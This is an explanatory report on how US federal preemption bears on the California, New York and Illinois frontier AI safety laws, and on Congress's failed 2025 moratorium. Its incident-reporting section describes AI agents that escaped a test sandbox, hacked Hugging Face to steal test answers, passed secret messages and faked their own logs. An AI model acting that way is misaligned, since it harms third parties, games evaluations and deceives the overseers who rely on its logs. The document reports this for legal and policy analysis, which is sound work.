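# US federal preemption of state AI safety laws and the credibility of US commitments

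## How authority over AI is divided in the United States

No federal statute governs the safety of frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems near the limit of what AI can currently do. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on the subject. These laws rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The executive branch opposes state regulation of AI. President Donald Trump's reason is that a clutter of state rules is too risky for an industry in a race with China, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. Congress has not settled the matter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in early December 2026, none of which would displace stronger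 state laws.

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. They address catastrophic risk, the risk that such a model causes mass casualties or very large property damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that US bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Whether those laws last and whether the United States can make commitments to other governments about the same risks both depend on how the Constitution divides authority between the states and the federal government.

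### State power and federal supremacy

States can regulate AI without federal permission because each has a general power to govern for the health, safety and welfare of its people, which courts call the police power. The federal government must instead base every law on a power the Constitution grants it. For AI, that would usually be the power to regulate interstate commerce.

The Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it, even when their own state's constitution or statutes conflict with it. Federal law can therefore displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, groups the Supreme Court's preemption cases by how federal law displaces state law.

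In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not legislate on some subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline, and the Supreme Court held that this wording blocked a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertise their fares.

Courts infer field preemption, even without express wording from Congress, where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave states no room to regulate. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced a Pennsylvania statute requiring foreigners to register with the state and carry a card, because Congress had already enacted a complete registration scheme. In a preempted field, even a state rule that agrees with federal policy is invalid.

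Conflict preemption applies when a state law interferes with a federal one. In some cases, nobody can obey both laws. The Supreme Court gave the example of a federal law forbidding the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law forbidding the sale of those with less than 8%. In other cases, a company could obey both laws, but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Judges have more discretion in these obstacle cases. The Court has warned against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into whether state laws are in tension with federal aims, and Justice Clarence Thomas has called the obstacle cases inconsistent with the Constitution.

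All three kinds of preemption depend on a federal law. Express preemption needs statutory text that overrides state law, field preemption needs a scheme of federal regulation or a dominant federal interest, and conflict preemption needs a federal requirement or purpose that the state law conflicts with. Congress has enacted no such law on frontier AI safety, so state laws have very little federal law to conflict with. Federal lawyers can still argue that an older, general statute reaches AI, or that a state law burdens interstate commerce so heavily that it violates the Constitution even without a federal statute. Both arguments are harder to make than one based on an express preemption clause.

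Courts sometimes presume that federal law leaves the states' historic police powers alone unless displacing them was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". Safety laws are close to the core of those powers. But as the Congressional Research Service notes, the Supreme Court has invoked the presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply where a statute expressly preempts state law. Most appeals courts that have since considered the question have agreed, though one has not. An explicit preemption clause would therefore probably meet less resistance in court than implied preemption.

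Under the other doctrine, Congress may regulate individuals but not states. The Supreme Court explained in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) that a preemption clause is therefore valid only if its best reading gives rights to private parties or places restrictions on them. The airline clause is valid because, although it seems to address the states, in substance it gives carriers a right to set fares subject only to federal rules. A clause preempting state AI laws would similarly have to give rights to developers or place restrictions on them.

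### Floors and ceilings

Federal law can set a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules, or a ceiling, which displaces stricter ones as well. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a state gave them 24. If the federal rule is a floor, the state's 24-hour deadline stands, and a developer that meets it also meets the federal one. If the federal rule is a ceiling, the state's deadline is displaced, and developers have 72 hours there, as they do everywhere else.

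A state deadline slower than the federal one makes no practical difference under either arrangement, because the developer must meet the federal one anyway. In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) found that New York's bill that summer set a deadline of 72 hours, while California's set one of fifteen days. A federal 72-hour floor would not affect New York's deadline but would make California's redundant.

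A court cannot tell from the numbers 72 and 24 alone which kind of rule Congress has made. A developer can obey both laws by reporting within 24 hours, so they do not conflict in the way the avocado rules do. If the statute does not address the question, a court has to decide whether Congress meant to stop states from requiring reports sooner than 72 hours, and the results are hard to predict. Federal car safety rules once let manufacturers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff could not sue under state law over a car without a driver's airbag, because preserving that choice was a federal goal. Regulators wanted a mix of devices so that costs would fall and the public would come to accept airbags. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court let a state claim proceed even though a federal rule gave manufacturers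 a choice between types of rear seatbelt, because that choice was not a significant objective of the rule.

Congress can state in a statute whether it preempts state law, so that courts don't have to infer its intent. Some federal statutes forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court reads those words as barring stricter state requirements even where a company could easily comply with both. Others contain a savings clause, a provision that protects certain state laws from preemption. For instance, one federal statute on hazardous substances lets states impose additional liability or requirements for releases of those substances within their borders.

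A savings clause does not end every dispute. Deadlines are easy to compare because they differ only in length, but much of AI safety law is harder to rank. If federal law required government testing before release and a state instead required an annual outside audit, it would be unclear which was stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this problem about the floor in one current House proposal, where it is unclear who would decide whether a given state law is "more protective".

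### What a president can do without Congress

A president can direct federal agencies, send government lawyers to court, use the discretion existing statutes give the executive, and make voluntary arrangements with companies. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and an executive order cannot create new legal duties for AI developers unless a statute already provides that power.

The administration's main move against state AI laws, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, stays within those limits. *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the order directs agencies to work on lawsuits, guidance and funding conditions but does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate anything. The firm's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares this with airlines and car emissions, where the federal government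 also wanted one national standard. Congress chose uniformity in those cases, whereas the executive is pursuing it alone here. *Executive Order Tries to Thwart “Onerous” AI State Regulation*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that preemption by executive decree, without a clear delegation from Congress, is not generally accepted constitutional practice. Federal regulations can displace state law, but an agency can issue them only under authority that Congress has given it.

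Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote that the president lacks the authority "to 'eliminate' state laws or to ban state AI regulation," as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. His advocacy group has contested each of these federal moves, but the law firms' reading of the legal question is much the same.

Where Congress has already delegated power, a president can act quickly and forcefully. On June 12, 2026, the federal government used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Without an applicable statute, the executive has had to rely on companies' consent. According to CSIS, the White House considered some form of government review before release after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The order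 it issued in June set up only a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models.

In September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House task force on AI adopted a formal charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and on December 3 its chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding,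 so a company that misses the December deadline breaks no law, whereas Illinois has made an independent audit a legal duty.

Voluntary arrangements can still have an effect, because a company that wants government contracts, export licenses or goodwill has reasons to cooperate. Hashim and colleagues say that a pending bill requiring federal approval before release would, in effect, formalize what the administration already does. But a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it, and the next president can drop it. Only an act of Congress can bind developers by law across the whole country or displace the state laws outright.

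### How much risk, and who can say

An acceptable risk level is the amount of catastrophic risk an authority is willing to allow. The authority can state it as a number, a test or a procedure, and this choice affects who decides whether a risk is acceptable.

A law could set a numerical limit on risk as a probability, for example by forbidding the release of any model with more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of killing 100 people. Anyone could then see what risk the government had accepted and compare it with the risks it accepts elsewhere. But nobody can yet measure such a probability for an AI model with any confidence. The casualty figures in the state laws define how large a harm must be for the law to cover it, but don't limit its probability.

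A test describes the acceptable level of risk in words, which someone must then apply. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model in the state if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Enforcers, and eventually judges, would have decided what counted as unreasonable for each model. In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a different test for an order then under study, saying models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe." Taken literally, that test is far stricter than New York's, but the order that followed was voluntary and did not impose it.

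A purely procedural rule requires an AI developer to assess the risks of its model, write down how it will reduce them, publish the document and report incidents. CSIS found versions of the first three duties in all nine frameworks it compared, which included state bills, the European Union's code of practice and industry proposals. The published document must cover what the developer will do when risk reaches an unacceptable level, but the developer decides what that level is. The American Enterprise Institute defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair argument, and regulators can check compliance without solving the problem of measuring risk. However, two companies can both obey the rule while running very different risks.

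Several bodies could claim to speak for the United States on AI. The president conducts diplomacy, and the Supreme Court has counted interference with that role against a state law. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), it held that federal sanctions on Burma displaced a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, partly because the state law undermined the president's capacity "to speak for the Nation with one voice." But that decision rested on a sanctions statute in which Congress had deliberately given the president discretion, and no comparable statute exists for AI.

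Congress could set a binding standard for every developer and decide whether states may be stricter, but it has done neither. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. CAISI can report what it finds, but the agreements do not give it the power to license models. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would all put a new regulator in the department. Under the strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, making that judgment for the whole country.

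State AI safety laws are already binding and have effects beyond state borders, as Phillips-Robins and Singer expected in 2025 given the size and importance of the states involved. But no governor can commit the other 49 states. Since the state laws mostly prescribe procedures and the federal arrangements are voluntary, developers decide by default, in their own safety frameworks, how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

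Other governments have reason to care how the United States divides authority over AI, because the harms in question, such as an engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack, would reach their countries too. A government asked to restrain its own developers in return for American restraint will also want to know whether the official making the offer can bind the companies, the states and the next administration.

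## What the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced, would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to undergo yearly outside audits, and to have a way to shut a model down. OpenAI's leaders had opposed it, and eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

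In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which left out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. She signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE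 Act)*, and removed the original ban on deploying models that create an "unreasonable" risk. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and until then only California's is in force.

### Who the laws cover, and for which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 computing operations, including when a developer builds on an earlier model. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power.

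Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined large developers by computing, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the switch to revenue among the amendment's main changes. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue is therefore not "large", however capable its models are. In California, it must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, but it need not publish a safety framework.

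SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
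- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information already public in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
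| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
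| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on safety risks | None in the act | Yes, with confidential reporting channels |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

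### Each developer sets its own limit

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten and no maximum probability of catastrophe.

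Suppose one company's framework rules out releasing any model that could give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. A second company's framework allows such a release if filters block most requests for that help. Both frameworks are lawful. If both companies then release equally dangerous models with filters that block most of these requests, the first has broken California law by violating its own framework, and the second has not. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

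There are some pressures the other way. The frameworks are public, so customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

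The legislature acknowledged that the law leaves much to companies. The bill's findings state that its aim is transparency and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, was more critical in an interview with Fortune (2026). He said the law requires companies, at minimum, to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

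The New York and Illinois laws use the same design as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two.

### What a developer must report, and when

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

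- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

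Because these definitions require an injury, the developer of the world's most capable model would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its weights if nobody was hurt in the process.

Suppose a large developer that operates in all three states loses control of a model, and someone is injured. If the company discovers this on December 10, 2026, and concludes the same day that it is a critical safety incident, it must file one report, with California's Office of Emergency Services, by December 25. It doesn't have to report to New York or Illinois, because their laws will not yet be in force.

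If day 0 is instead January 11, 2027, the company must report by January 14 to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. By the same date, it must also report to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California's report is due on January 26. If the incident still threatens imminent death or serious injury, the Illinois deadline is January 12, and the company must also tell a suitable authority in California, such as the police, by that date.

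New York's 72-hour reporting deadline could fall later than California's 15-day one. Under Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15 days start at discovery. A company that investigated for three weeks before reaching a conclusion could miss California's deadline and still meet New York's.

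These incident reports can be short. California requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

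If a loss of control injures nobody, the first three kinds of incident usually don't apply, and the company has to report it only if the fourth does. Something similar happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

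Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI found each element of the fourth definition uncertain. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but in July nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The breach happened during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not deception. The hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack caused little financial damage and no injuries.

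At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official of the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make the case for deception much stronger than it was when Snow spoke, but they do not settle whether the incident showed a higher risk of mass casualties. Under the law, a developer must make that judgment before the state has seen any facts. Arnold and Llerena object to this because an incident report is meant to produce the information needed for such a judgment.

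Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, but an audit requirement would at least have let outsiders look for problems. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require monitoring for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI would define those incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely matches the Hugging Face breach but excludes many other ways of losing control of a model.

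### Federal rules that can replace state reports

SB 53 lets a developer report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state one. The Office of Emergency Services must first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's on incident reporting and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California. A developer then declares to the office that it intends to comply with the federal standard. After that, meeting the standard counts as meeting California's reporting requirements, and failing to meet it violates California law.

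This differs from preemption because California decides whether the federal rule is good enough and must withdraw the designation if the rule later becomes too weak. The clause covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish frameworks and protect whistleblowers.

Because guidance documents qualify, the clause could give a voluntary federal standard some legal force. If the Commerce Department published guidance asking developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and California designated it, a developer that opted in and then missed that deadline would face a state penalty. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York has a similar provision that lets the new office in its Department of Financial Services approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting.

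SB 53 has two other exceptions for federal authority. It does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which would be true even without this provision, or where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could therefore release a developer from part of the law through a procurement contract, without an act of Congress, as long as the developer could not comply with both the contract and that part of the law.

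### Employees and auditors

Companies decide what counts as a reportable incident, so a state depends on insiders or outside checkers to learn when a company has decided wrongly, and California relies on insiders. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or has broken SB 53. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

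The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who comes across a problem by chance may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments to the bill.

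New York's final law has no whistleblower protection or audit requirement, although earlier drafts had both, according to MultiState. Illinois's law has both. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, and the law sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. This is a real change because outsiders currently see only what a company agrees to show them. For instance, METR and Redwood Research agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how effective its safeguards had been. But an Illinois auditor will mostly check a developer against the framework that the developer wrote, so the audit makes the framework harder to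 violate but does not make its requirements stricter.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a violation, claiming that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the claim (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026), and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

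On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. The suit rests at least mainly on older, more general law. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, and California courts let plaintiffs show that a practice was unlawful by showing that it violated another statute. The state could therefore use a violation of SB 53 to support its claim under that law, but it does not have to.

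The facts alleged in California's suit against OpenAI are close to what SB 53 regulates. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

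The older, general laws on nuisance and unfair competition probably suit the state's purpose better than SB 53. SB 53 lets the attorney general collect up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI, and its enforcement section doesn't provide for court orders to change how a company tests its models. Bonta is asking for such an order, and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. If he wins, a judge in San Francisco will decide what precautions are adequate for training and testing frontier models, which the legislature declined to do in SB 53. Congress is also less likely to preempt the older laws by accident, because a federal statute that preempted state laws specifically about frontier AI might leave the general laws in force.

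Four days earlier, nonprofits including Public Citizen had filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on that law. Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, so private groups that want to sue developers need another legal basis.

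### How far the three laws differ

Companies and the White House complain that differing state laws form a patchwork that is costly to follow. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, uses the word for these statutes in particular, saying the Illinois law "adds to an emerging patchwork" of state AI rules.

The texts of the frontier laws offer limited support for the complaint. The three laws share their main definitions, their thresholds and the duty to publish a framework. New York amended its law partly to match California's, which Morrison Foerster expects may ease some of the difficulty of complying in several states. The four items New York requires in an incident report, as reprinted by the insurance publisher IRMI, match California's almost word for word.

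The remaining differences mostly concern how much a developer must do and how quickly, so a company can satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point. It would report every incident within 72 hours of discovery, or 24 in an emergency, hire the auditor that Illinois requires, and give its staff the protections of California and Illinois. It would also have more paperwork and would have to notify four government offices when one might be enough. But most of this burden falls on companies with revenues above $500 million, which had written safety frameworks before any state required them. The law firms' comparisons of the statutes show that no developer has to choose which state to obey, but they do not measure compliance costs, so they cannot show that the burden is trivial.

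The patchwork complaint is stronger against state AI laws in general, which cover very different subjects, such as automated decisions about people in Colorado's AI Act. It may also become stronger against the frontier laws as officials begin to apply them. Pozza and colleagues point out that New York's new office can make its own rules, which could diverge from the shared text. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the state's definitions of frontier models and developers. States could also interpret the same words differently. California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face breach was not a critical safety incident, but a regulator in New York or Illinois could apply the same definition to a similar breach next year and reach the opposite conclusion.

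## How Congress tried and failed to halt state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025, before any of the three states had enacted its frontier law, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed to stop every state from enforcing AI laws for ten years. They put this moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the center of President Trump's agenda. The moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Republican senators rewrote it several times in June, and the Senate removed it from the bill on July 1.

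### The House's ten-year ban

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium by 29 votes to 24, after Democrats tried to remove it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the version that the full House passed. Section 43201 would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included any process based on statistics or data analysis that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, so the ban covered much more than what most people would call AI.

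Between the committee vote and the floor vote, the drafters exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. The text also protected laws that make AI easier to deploy and general laws that treat AI the same way as other software doing a comparable job, but it joined these two conditions with "and". Read literally, this meant an ordinary consumer protection statute stayed enforceable against an AI company only if the statute's main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, and almost no such statute has that purpose.

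Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed the laws at risk in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Her list included Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is talking to an AI system, and provisions in 17 states that let people opt out of automated profiling. It also included laws that let political candidates sue over deepfakes, and rules on how state agencies buy and use AI. Cantwell opposed the ban and had reason to read it broadly, but its wording covers most of her examples.

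The House text would clearly have covered frontier safety laws. California's SB 53 makes developers write and publish documents about their models, and the state enforces it with civil penalties, so neither the criminal exemption nor the one for general laws would have applied. If the House text had become law with the rest of the package on July 4, 2025, California could have passed SB 53 that September but could not have enforced it until July 2035.

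A state that ignored the House ban would have lost in court but would not have lost any money. The $500 million in the section was for the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems. The House passed the package on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

### The Byrd rule

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because opponents can otherwise keep debate going indefinitely. Budget reconciliation limits debate on certain tax and spending bills, so a simple majority can pass them. Republicans held 53 seats and used reconciliation to pass the package without Democratic votes.

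The Byrd rule, named for Senator Robert Byrd, limits this shortcut to budget matters. Any senator can object to a provision that does not affect the budget, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy purpose. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure. Overriding the ruling normally takes 60 votes.

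The House text was unlikely to survive Senate procedure because a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. Even Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted a single national rule, told reporters in May that he was unsure whether it could get through, according to Fortune (2025).

### Tying the ban to broadband money

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to solve the problem by attaching the moratorium to federal spending. His June 5 version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service, and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure. States that enforced AI laws could not receive the money. The full text, in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025),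 omits the House's exemption for criminal laws. Without that exemption, the moratorium could have blocked a Utah law extending the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium.

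Cruz's first draft would still have barred states from enforcing AI laws, whether or not they took the new money. After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to the funding and renamed it a "temporary pause". The committee published another revision on June 25, and the Center for American Progress reported that the changes satisfied the parliamentarian.

The senators then argued about how much money a state would lose. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* calls the AI program "optional" and says participating states could still enforce "tech-neutral" laws, such as consumer protection laws. Cantwell replied in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text put the entire $42.45 billion at risk.

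The federal government had already committed, or "obligated", $317 million to Utah, but Utah had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. Cantwell read the bill as freezing that money until Utah certified that it was not enforcing its AI laws. The Commerce Department could also cancel Utah's original award and offer the money again with the new condition attached. Utah could therefore lose the $317 million even if it never applied for a share of the $500 million.

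Cruz was still denying this on June 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The June 5 draft supports Cantwell's claim, because it would have let the department take back BEAD grants from any state that did not comply. Her claim is less clearly right about the later text, but a state with a half-built broadband program would still have had to take the risk of losing its grant seriously.

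The dispute exposed a weakness in using money to get around the Byrd rule. Split evenly, $500 million comes to about $10 million a state, which California could easily turn down to keep its AI laws. Threatening the whole broadband program would have put far more pressure on states, but it would also have hurt rural states whose Republican senators Cruz needed. Cruz's attempt to satisfy the Byrd rule "backfired", as Axios (2025) put it, because opposing groups quickly began warning states that all of their broadband money was in danger.

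### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the loudest Republican opponent. She wanted to protect child safety laws and her state's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to copy a musician's voice without consent. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a new text that cut the pause to five years and let states keep enforcing laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's rights over their own name, voice and likeness. According to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*, the pause would apply to states that wanted access to the $500 million.

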